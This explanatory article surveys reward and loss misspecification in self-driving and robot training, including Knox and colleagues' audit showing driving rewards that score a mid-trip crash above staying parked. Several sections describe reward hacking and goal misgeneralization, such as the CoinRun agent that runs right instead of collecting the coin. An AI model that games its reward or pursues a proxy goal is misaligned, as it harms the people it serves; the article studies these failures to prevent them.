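# Loss-function misspecification in learned driving and robotic systems

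## What a loss function says and what it leaves out

Loss-function misspecification is a mismatch between the quantity that engineers train a machine-learning system to improve and the result they want from it. It can arise in any learned system, but in driving and robotics the consequences are physical because the system moves a machine among people. Engineers write down a measure of how well or badly a self-driving car or warehouse robot is doing, rather than what it should do in every circumstance. A training algorithm then adjusts the machine's controller through many small corrections until the measure improves, but nothing in this process protects what the measure omits.

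In machine learning, a loss function gives the number that training minimizes. Control engineers call this number a cost. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so training maximizes it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning based on trial and error, usually uses rewards.

### A delivery robot and its reward

A small wheeled robot carrying groceries along a crowded pavement observes its surroundings several times a second and chooses a speed and a direction. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns these observations into actions. After each step, a formula written by the designers assigns a reward.

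*HEIGHT* (2024), a paper on robot navigation in crowded and cramped spaces, uses a typical reward formula. The robot receives 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 20 for touching a person or an obstacle. It loses a fraction of a point for coming within a quarter of a metre of either. It also loses points for spinning fast, and 0.025 points at every time step to discourage dawdling. On ordinary steps, it also earns four points for each metre it moves closer to the goal. This last term is an example of reward shaping, which makes learning easier by adding reward for behaviour that the designers expect to lead to a good outcome.

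The sum of the rewards over one trip is the return. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return on average. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues' *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$ is

$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

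where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: at 0.95, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.6. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that varies from trip to trip, such as where the robot starts and how the pedestrians move.

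Because all the terms are added into one sum, each can be traded off against any other. Under the *HEIGHT* reward, ignoring discounting, a collision lowers the total as much as 800 time steps of delay, and five metres of progress would offset it. The weights set these trade-offs even if nobody chose them deliberately.

Designers penalize collisions differently. *HEIGHT* gives the same penalty for hitting a wall as for hitting a pedestrian. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the main part of the reward deducts 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle, and adds 1 for reaching the goal. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) distinguishes collisions by fault. Its largest penalty is for running into a pedestrian, followed by hitting a fixed obstacle and then running out of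 time. The smallest is for a collision in which a pedestrian walks into the robot, since the robot is not solely responsible. Other things equal, a trip that ends with such a collision therefore scores better than one that runs out of time. This ranking is defensible if penalties should reflect blame but odd if they should reflect injury, and no amount of sensor data could settle which they should reflect.

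### From intention to written reward

The intended objective is what designers and other affected people want from the robot, whether or not anyone has written it down. The designed reward, or proxy, is the formula on which the robot trains. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual design process. An engineer characterises the desired behaviour, writes a reward function whose best policy would show that behaviour, trains a policy, and checks what it does. This normally takes several rounds, each with its own costly training run. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) calls the distance between the intended objective and the resulting behaviour the "intent-to-behavior gap".

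Part of that gap can arise before training starts. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a strict test for the written reward formula. A reward captures a designer's preferences if the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when its expected sum of rewards is higher, once the sum covers enough steps. A formula for a robot on a real pavement will probably fail that test for some pair of policies. A failure counts as misspecification when the designed reward differs from the intended objective in a way that changes which behaviour scores better. Reward hacking occurs when training exploits such a difference, producing behaviour that scores well on the designed reward but badly on the intended objective.

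Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted these faults into three kinds, with examples from road traffic. In misweighting, the reward includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A city might want short commutes and also gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions; a reward that gives acceleration too little weight will produce faster trips but more emissions. In an ontological misspecification, the reward uses the wrong quantity to measure the right concept. Congestion could mean long average commutes or low average speed, and a controller can improve one while worsening the other, as a simulated car did in their experiments by not merging. In a misspecification of scope, the reward measures too small a domain. If a city monitors speed only on its highways, a controller can keep those clear by pushing the congestion onto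 local streets.

The borders between these categories are not sharp. Pan and colleagues class an epidemic-control reward that ignores political cost as ontological, although leaving out a consideration could also be seen as giving it a weight of zero. The classification is still useful for deciding how to repair a reward. An engineer can fix wrong proportions by changing a number, but changing the weights will not fix a reward that tracks average speed when the city cares about commuting time, or one that has no readings from the side streets.

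### Two ways into a pit

Bad behaviour does not prove that the reward is wrong, because training may have failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. A small classroom program, Jueng's *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), separates the two cases. It uses a five-by-five grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, eight steps apart. Two cells are walls and two are pits, and falling into a pit ends the attempt. Reaching the goal adds 10 points, falling into a pit subtracts 10, and every other step subtracts 0.1.

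The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in cell $s$. After each move it corrects the entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\bigr)$$

The new entry is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one. The fresh estimate is the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the action $b$ with the highest estimated value in the next cell $s'$, and its weight is $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. The value of the goal therefore spreads backwards through the table one cell per visit, and only after the agent has reached the goal. The agent makes a random move 30% of the time to find new routes.

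Jueng then changed the reward for falling into a pit to +5 in one version and +20 in another. In both versions, the trained agent headed straight for a pit in all ten runs. But the grid is small enough for a standard calculation to find the optimal policy exactly, and that policy differs between the two versions. The nearest pit is four steps from the start. With a discount factor of 0.95, a pit with reward $R$ gives a return of about $0.857R - 0.285$, while the goal gives 6.38. The two returns are equal at $R = 7.774$, so the optimal policy heads for the goal when the pit reward is +5 and for the pit when it is +20.

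At +20 the pit is worth 16.86, far more than the goal, so the agent is correctly optimising a reward that was written wrongly. At +5 the pit is worth only about 4.0, so the best policy is still to walk to the goal. The agent fails to learn this because the pit is closer and ends the attempt, which leaves few chances to discover the goal. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits to first mistaking it for reward hacking.

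That diagnosis is right about the best policy, but it slightly understates the problem with the +5 reward. Wandering forever has a discounted return of −2. Falling into the pit returned about −8.9 under the original reward, much worse than wandering, but returns 4.0 under the edited one, much better. The edit therefore reversed the ranking of these two behaviors, though it left the best policy unchanged. A half-trained agent mostly follows policies well below the best one, so a reward with the right optimum can still guide it poorly during training.

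Outside a toy grid, this check usually can't be done, because nobody can compute the best possible policy for a robot on a busy pavement. Current deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, is not guaranteed to find that policy either, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. An engineer who watches a delivery robot clip a pedestrian's heel therefore often cannot tell whether to rewrite the reward or train for longer.

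### When training cannot tell two goals apart

An agent can behave wrongly even when its reward is correct and its training is thorough. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. The agent received 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else, as the designers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

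In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but behaves as though it were pursuing a different reward. In one experiment, an agent trained to get a coin seemed to have learned to move right instead. This is an inference from its behaviour, and "move to the tall wall at the end" would fit much of the same evidence, although further tests favoured "move right". The training levels gave no grounds for choosing between "move right" and "get the coin", because every policy that did well on one did well on the other. A delivery robot whose customers always waited at the far end of the street during training could go wrong in the same way, and no revision of its score for successful deliveries would expose the problem.

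A training set that includes a few situations separating the intended goal from a proxy may still fail to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a short argument. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training situations separates the two goals. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in Q-learning.) A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in those situations and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. Real training stops near the optimum, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha$ is no greater than $\varepsilon$, a policy with the wrong goal can meet that standard and be accepted as fully trained.

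The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. It happened readily in the paper's maze experiments. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels failed in two of three games until about 10% of the levels were revealing, while 1% was enough in the third. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% greatly improved results in CoinRun. No single percentage appears to be safe across tasks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a different objective, in which an adversary selects the training situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return. In most of their tests, this worked even when revealing cases were far rarer. But the proof behind it relies on the reward being correct in those rare cases, where a designer is least likely to have checked the formula.

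### What an average conceals

The theorem depends on averaging, because errors confined to a small fraction of the training situations barely change the mean. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) argues more broadly against treating a good average as evidence of safety. It starts from a definition in the engineering literature, that making a system safe means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that leaves even those probabilities unknown. An outcome counts as a harm only if its human cost exceeds some threshold.

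Standard training minimises a quantity called the empirical risk,

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

which is the average, over $m$ training examples, of the loss $L$ between the prediction $h(x_i)$ and the correct answer $y_i$. Varshney and Alemzadeh grant that this deals with risk, and does so automatically, an advantage that many other branches of engineering lack. Their complaint is that it leaves epistemic uncertainty untouched. The examples may come from a different mix of situations than the one the machine will meet, and often nobody can find out what that mix is. Examples drawn from the right mix will still be missing wherever events are rare. In those regions the output depends on the built-in leanings of the model, with no data to correct them. For robots and vehicles the space of possible outcomes is so large that training data cannot cover it even thinly.

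Rare harms also add little to the average loss. If a pedestrian detector misses a person in ten of its million training images, at a loss of 1 each, those misses add 0.00001 to the average. Reducing the loss on every other image by 0.0001 would lower the average about ten times as much as detecting all ten people.

An average loss doesn't show how large the error is for any one person. Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) contrasts a web portal that picks news stories with a medical model that doctors will use on a handful of patients. The portal's operator cares about performance over millions of clicks, but for those patients the largest error matters more than the mean.

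A standard loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth, regardless of the circumstances. An error of half a metre in a pedestrian's predicted position produces the same loss whether she is across the street or directly in front of the wheels. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this because designers can add a penalty for hitting someone, as the delivery rewards above do. But somebody has to guess the size of that penalty, and the expected return is still an average over whatever situations training happened to include.

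Some decision theorists hold the philosophical view that probabilities can express all uncertainty, which would leave no separate category of uncertainty for training to miss. Varshney and Alemzadeh note this view but keep the distinction. Their practical conclusion holds either way, because the empirical risk weights only the examples it has and contains no probabilities for situations outside the training set.

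### Where safety engineering stands

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study of the field as of the end of 2024, similarly finds that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. Errors therefore rise when conditions change and the rare cases become common.

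The study shows the size of the gap by comparing a leading image classifier's 97.0% accuracy with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the accuracy is measured on single photographs in a research benchmark, while the required error rate applies to a complete system. The committee wants engineers to build systems that stay safe when a learned component errs, for instance by backing up cameras with radar and lidar (laser ranging) and by using components that reliably report their uncertainty. It does not conclude that engineers should keep learned components out of vehicles.

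For training, the National Academies recommend dividing a system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and requiring lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm. One way to do this is cost-sensitive learning, which gives some errors more weight than others. Researchers have also tried replacing the average with a measure of the worst outcomes. Either method would help the pedestrian detector that missed ten people.

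A conventional component has a written specification, but for a learned component the training examples are the specification, so any scenario missing from the examples is also missing from the specification. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs offer some protection. However, a network learns to represent only the features its training task required, so a detector can miss a new object that differs in some other respect. The validity of these detectors also rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

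Two terms help distinguish the resulting problems. Hazardous uncertainty is epistemic uncertainty where some possible outcomes involve serious or irreversible harm. A delivery robot's uncertainty is hazardous if it cannot tell whether the shape ahead is a rubbish bag or a crouching child, but not if it cannot tell whether its customer lives at number 12 or number 14. An unanticipated situation is one that the designers did not consider when they chose the loss, the training data or the tests. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) regard such situations as inevitable, because designers check a reward against the scenarios they have in mind and the machine then meets others.

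Designers can foresee thick fog without knowing how their robot will perform in it, and many things that nobody foresaw are harmless. Surprises can also happen without extreme conditions. The National Academies describe streets and hospitals as open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even within the conditions that the designers approved.

Suppose the robot comes upon a fallen power cable. The 2026 reward deducts 0.05 for touching an obstacle, whether it is the cable or a hedge. The study recommends slowing down and looking again when a machine cannot identify an object, and leaving a wide margin if the object is new and might move. A reward like the one in *HEIGHT* deducts 0.025 points for every extra time step, so the robot will have learned to take the extra time only if haste ended badly somewhere in its training.

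## Driving rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

A reward that penalizes every second of delay also penalizes caution, and anyone who has the formula can calculate by how much before training starts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, did this for published research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when their survey began and several from respected venues devoted to driving. They say they chose ten of these arbitrarily for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a trip, so the team got the missing details from the other nine papers' authors.

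The audit consists of eight checks, most of which need only the formula and some arithmetic. Under the first five, a reward is faulty if it gives credit for driving habits instead of results, ranks two trips in the opposite order from nearly everyone, favors driving that is riskier than people would accept, has a loophole that a trained car can exploit, or omits something that matters. The other three only raise warnings, and they cover terms that measure the same outcome twice, weights that the designers tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

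### Points for good habits

Reward shaping is tempting because much of a trip's value becomes clear only at the end, when the passenger has or hasn't arrived. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 publications use it, and they consider two more arguable. The rewarded behaviours include staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and keeping the wheel straight, while one reward function penalizes having the turn signal on.

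Each of these habits is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Goals that people actually have can also conflict, as when a penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration that would avoid a crash. According to the audit, people do want to save fuel, so trading some of it against other goals can leave them better off overall, and with the right weights the fuel term would hardly affect the number of crashes. Nobody wants a straight steering wheel for its own sake, so there is no benefit in rewarding a car for one if that makes it less safe.

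Some forms of shaping provably leave the set of best policies unchanged, but they require the designer to write the shaping term separately from the true reward. Eight of the ten closely studied rewards contain shaping, and none of those eight papers separates it from the true reward or offers such a guarantee. Only one, by Jaritz and colleagues, discusses a side effect. They trained a car in a racing game on a reward that favoured the middle of the track, and reported that the car missed the best racing lines partly because it always tried to stay in the centre.

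That is the audit's only example of a loophole in a driving reward. A reviewer can confirm a suspected loophole by editing the bad behaviour out of a recorded trip, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the return falls. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because designers had already removed them by trial and error.

### 501 points for half a trip

A reviewer can test how a reward function ranks outcomes by comparing the returns of two trips that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In the audit's main example, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that any appropriate set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a certain crash.

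Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced an open-source driving simulator of that name and trained a car in it on a reward with five terms. On the audit's account, the reward at each step amounts to

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a change since the previous step. Here $d$ is the distance covered along the route in metres, $v$ is the speed in kilometres per hour, $c$ is collision damage, and $s$ and $o$ are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane. For the calculation, Knox and colleagues assume a trip of 1 km, a final speed of 60 km/h and a damage scale from 0 to 1.

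A parked car scores 0. A car that completes its trip scores 1,003, with 1,000 for distance and 3 for speed. A car that crashes halfway gets 500 for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for ending up entirely outside its lane and 0.00002 for being completely wrecked. Its total is about 501, so crashing scores higher than staying parked.

A car trained on this reward still scores better by avoiding a crash when it can, because a crash halfway through a trip forfeits the reward for the second half. The fault matters when the car cannot drive safely, for instance in a severe storm, and should stay parked. Under this reward, a car that crashes halfway through every trip outscores one that never leaves its parking space.

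The result does not depend on the length of the trip. Average distances in the tasks that Dosovitskiy and colleagues set ranged from 100 to 770 metres, and driving half of any of those before crashing still earns more reward than staying parked. The assumption about the scale of damage is weaker. Their paper describes damage as the accumulated impact from collisions but doesn't give its range, so the true values may have been much larger than 1. However, damage would have to reach about 25 million to cancel the reward for the first half of a 1 km trip.

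This calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth task, a collision appears impossible. Seven of the nine give the crash a higher return than the parked car. In most of these, the car earns points for speed or progress at every step but loses points for a crash only once. CIRL, a 2018 system that combines imitation and reinforcement learning, adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour to its reward ten times a second and deducts 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car makes up that deduction in two steps. In a 2020 paper by Toromanoff and colleagues, the car can earn one point per step and loses one point for a crash. One of the seven rewards is for the racing game, where real-world safety is not a concern.

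### The crash rate at which parking breaks even

Checking that a reward function ranks a certain crash below a parked car is a weak test, because real decisions about whether to drive involve only a small chance of a crash. A reward function can pass this test and still score driving above staying parked when the crash risk is absurdly high. The indifference point is the crash risk at which the two options have equal expected reward.

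Suppose a car completes a fraction $p$ of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest. Writing $G$ for the return of a trip, driving and parking have the same value when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The left side is the number of completed trips per crash. The right side is the reward lost by crashing instead of parking, divided by the reward gained by completing a trip. Because the car also covers half a trip before each crash, the distance per crash at the indifference point is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)$ times the length of a trip. For the CARLA reward, the right side is negative, so driving earns more reward than parking at any crash rate.

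The strictest of the nine rewards comes from *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), a system that steers a simulated car through crowds of pedestrians. It uses a reward as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but it plans by searching through possible futures, guided by neural networks trained to imitate a slower planner. The car loses 0.1 points per time step and another 0.1 whenever it speeds up or slows down. It loses $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second.

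A typical trip, on the audit's estimates, covers 40 metres in 29.6 seconds with 18.2 changes of speed. At ten steps a second, completing it returns −31.42. Staying parked until the time limit of 120 seconds returns −120. A car that crashes halfway loses 15.71 on the way and 2,326 in the collision, at an average speed of 1.35 metres per second, for a total of about −2,342. The right side of the formula is then about 2,222 divided by 88.6, or 25 completed trips per crash. That gives $p = 0.9617$ and a distance of 1.02 km per collision. (The audit's appendix prints the crash return as −515.71, which omits the $v^2$ part of the penalty, but its final figures match the full formula.)

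The other reward that passes the ordering test comes from a paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. Its indifference point is one crash every 0.11 km, or about five successful crossings per crash.

Both figures depend on how long the parked car has to wait. The 120-second limit in *LeTS-Drive* is a convenience of the simulation, not part of the task. Without it, the parked car would keep losing a point every second, and after 39 minutes would have lost as much as the car that crashed. For the intersection, the audit used a 20-second limit. If the limit is instead the 60 seconds that Isele and colleagues allowed when the view was blocked, and nothing else changes, the distance per crash falls from 110 metres to about 47.

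Knox and colleagues compared these distances with rough estimates for American drivers. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Even the *LeTS-Drive* reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. That ratio implies that the teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would crash about once every 75,000 km. The comparison is loose because the human figures include only crashes that the police recorded, while the reward counts any collision, even at walking pace, but such errors would have to be very large to close a 2,000-fold gap.

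### A penalty of 100 million

Suppose a designer wanted the CARLA reward to have its indifference point at 100,000 km per crash, slightly better than the sober teenager. On trips of 1 km, that means 99,999.5 completed trips for each crash. A completed trip is worth 1,003 points more than parking, so a trip that ends in a crash must return about −100.3 million points. The 501 points earned in the first half of that trip are negligible, so the collision penalty must be about 100 million points. The original reward's collision penalty is 0.00002 on the audit's damage scale.

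One objection to such a penalty is that the car would never learn to drive. A beginner that crashes on half its trips would lose about 50 million points per trip on average, and nothing by staying parked. Training would correctly favour parking, and a parked car gains no driving experience. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their car for 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. Even at a constant 60 km/h, that is less than 17,000 km, about a sixth of the distance needed to offset one crash, so a single crash during training would outweigh every trip the car completed.

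Recent experiments lend this objection some support. *DriveMind* (2025), a paper on training driving policies with the help of vision-language models, describes comparison systems whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. They tended to settle at or near zero speed. But standing still was the best policy for these systems because their rewards did not reward progress, whereas the objection concerns a reward under which driving well would score higher if the car could learn to do it. Another comparison in the paper, closer to that case, used a reward for smooth driving with large safety penalties, and the resulting cars were often overly cautious.

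Knox and colleagues reply that the right crash penalty for a beginner depends on how badly it drives, while the true reward should describe the task and stay the same whoever is driving. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, perhaps one trained by other means, or using reward shaping openly and rigorously. For example, a designer could set the true penalty first, begin training with a much smaller one and raise it to the true value as the car improves. The smaller penalty would help the car learn, and because it would end before training does, it would not change which final policy is best.

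Under the CARLA reward, a crash penalty of about 1,500 points makes driving worthwhile for a car that completes more than one trip per crash. The penalty would be about 10,500 for a car that completes ten trips per crash, and about a million for one that completes a thousand. The designer could keep raising the penalty in this way up to 100 million.

The reply is plausible, but the audit does not test it and leaves a demonstration to future research. The last stages could require a lot of driving, because to find out whether a car crashes more or less often than once in 100,000 km, it has to drive several times that far. This is possible in a simulator, provided that its crashes resemble real ones.

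### What else belongs in the sum

A larger penalty corrects one trade-off but doesn't account for outcomes the reward leaves out. The audit lists eight things a driving reward might need to cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. All ten of the closely studied rewards omit at least one, though most include time, collisions and progress in some form. Knox and colleagues call this exercise highly subjective, since a penalty for acceleration, for example, might count as partial coverage of fuel and comfort.

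Measures from outside reinforcement learning are even narrower. California requires companies to report how far their test vehicles travel between disengagements, when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. This figure covers only distance and one kind of bad event. It can also mislead, because a safety driver who intervenes early may prevent collisions but make the figure look worse.

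Adding terms can also cause the same harm to be counted twice. A collision penalty and a repair charge both count damage to the car, but both terms are still needed, the first to cover injuries to people and the second to discourage driving that wears out the brakes. The audit suggests splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair charge already includes it.

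Some of the missing items are hard to measure. The natural score for progress is the share of the route that the car has covered, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. If one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin, both average 0.5. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, as would most passengers. A better score would reflect what the passenger can do at each possible drop-off point, but the car seldom has that information. For example, it may have no way to tell whether someone travelling to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or wants a snack.

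A reward could score legality by the penalties for breaking traffic laws, but these include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison, and there is no agreed way to convert them to a single unit. The penalties also leave out harm to other people, which a collision term may already partly cover. The designer would have to work all of this out for every region where the car drives.

A passenger can have a poor experience on a trip where nothing went wrong. If the car brakes later than the passenger would have, they may spend a second wondering whether the car has detected the traffic ahead. Surveys could capture that, but people report their feelings unreliably and may not want to fill in a form after every ride. Repeat use of the service might be better evidence.

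### A price in dollars

Even with good measurements, a designer must combine metres, injuries and minutes into a single reward. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the reward becomes the expected change in net profit for everyone the trip affects. The terms then share a unit and need no separate weights. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving research that had used such a reward for training, although researchers have used monetary rewards in stock trading and tax collection.

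Death is one of the easier outcomes to price because government agencies already use a value of statistical life, which is scaled up from the value of a small reduction in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60.

Expressing rewards in money also makes a collision penalty easier to judge. The 100-million-point penalty above looks absurd mainly because the CARLA reward gives 1,003 points for a completed kilometre. If that kilometre were worth one dollar after costs, the same indifference point would require a penalty of about $100,000 for an average crash. People can debate that figure using evidence, such as how many crashes are fatal and how many only dent a bumper. They can also see that it depends on the value of the kilometre, because at two dollars per kilometre the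 penalty would have to double to keep the car equally careful.

Using money as the unit of reward still leaves the designer to value each outcome. There is a government figure for a death but no obvious one for a passenger's brief fright, and a dollar value for progress still has to distinguish dropping a passenger off halfway from cancelling the trip. The designer must also decide whose gains and losses count. According to the audit, the people with a stake in a car's behaviour, and the weight they deserve, differ between regions and between uses of the same car.

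### Whether later rewards do better

The audit covers research papers published up to 2020 and provides no evidence about what companies train their vehicles on. It evaluates reward formulas, but most of the papers with shaped rewards judged their trained cars by measures other than return, so a flawed reward did not necessarily mislead readers about how well the cars drove. A flawed reward does make it harder to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from unfinished training.

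The audit's returns also differ from those in training because Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, on the ground that discounting helps the learning algorithm and is not part of the task. Nearly all the papers used discounting in training. At the common discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for about 5% of its nominal penalty, so training may give a distant crash even less weight than the formula suggests.

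Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cover work up to 2023 and find many of the same faults. Most of the rewards they reviewed add their terms together, and others use weights that the designers set by hand. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty, which is the same for a scrape at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They point to the speed-dependent penalty in *LeTS-Drive* as a practical improvement. Nine publications omit comfort, none adapts its reward to the driving context, and the rewards consistently leave out economic matters such as fuel. They suggest ranking objectives by priority instead of weighting them.

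This confirmation is only partly independent, because the review includes several papers that Knox and colleagues had already examined, among them *CARLA*, CIRL and *LeTS-Drive*. It also does not repeat the ordering test on the newer rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues pass on the audit's warning that a car facing a blocked road might hit the obstacle because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a crash. They consider the eight checks hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and call for an automatic way to validate rewards.

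For a single formula, the ordering test takes a few lines. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which the review covers but the audit does not, deducts 200 points for a collision, ten million times the penalty in *CARLA*. At every step, it adds the car's speed in metres per second and subtracts 0.1. At the desired speed of 8, a car gains enough points to offset a crash in about 25 steps. The penalty is therefore too small for any straight trip that takes more than about 50 steps at that speed, because crashing halfway scores better than staying parked.

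Driving rewards have changed little since then. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre among the most common terms in work using the CARLA simulator. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward that adds points for distance and speed, and subtracts points for straying from the lane centre and a fixed penalty for a crash. Whether a crash scores higher than staying parked depends on the size of that penalty relative to what the car earns before crashing. The lane term is the kind of reward shaping the audit criticised, and it penalises a car for swerving around a pedestrian just as it does for drifting.

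## Rewards tuned until one training setup behaves

Designers edit a reward's formula between training runs until the behaviour looks right, and rarely work out in advance what the reward favours. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 reinforcement learning experts about their most recent reward, and 92% had designed it by trial and error. The audit of driving rewards treats this practice only as a warning sign, while the 2023 paper, which shares three authors with the audit, examines the damage the practice can do.

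A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error usually tests each draft with one learning algorithm and a few settings. The final reward may suit only that setup. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

### A grid with food in one corner

To detect overfitting, researchers need a true score to compare with the reward, and nobody has one for a car in traffic. Booth and colleagues therefore used a toy task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner, water in another and walls blocking some moves. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true score $M$ is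 the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking helps only by allowing the agent to eat.

The designed reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A designer who copies the true score gives 1 to the two fed combinations and 0 to the others. One who prefers shaping might add a small reward for not being thirsty.

Write $D_1$ for the setups on which a designer tuned a reward $r_1$, and $D$ for the wider range of setups in which someone might use it. The reward is overfitted if some other reward $r_2$ leads to lower true scores on $D_1$ but higher ones on $D$:

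$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_1] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_2]$$

Each term is the average true score of policies that trained on that reward in those setups.

The team generated 5,196 rewards by choosing each of the four numbers from nine values and dropping the combinations that obviously favour staying at the water. It then trained ten Q-learning agents on every reward in each setup, varying either the discount factor or the learning rate ($\alpha$ in the Q-learning formula). For each setup, it ranked the rewards by the agents' total true score over all of training, which favours fast learning as well as a good final policy.

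The rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings put a pair of rewards in the same order about 54% of the time. It was between 0.04 and 0.12 for the other comparisons of settings.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The team took 107 rewards that experts had written and trained agents with four algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is common in driving research. The rankings of the rewards under PPO and A2C agreed somewhat, with a tau of 0.25. For the other five pairs of algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13. One reward led to 232,055 fed steps over a training run with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The true score without any shaping was the best reward for both PPO and A2C.

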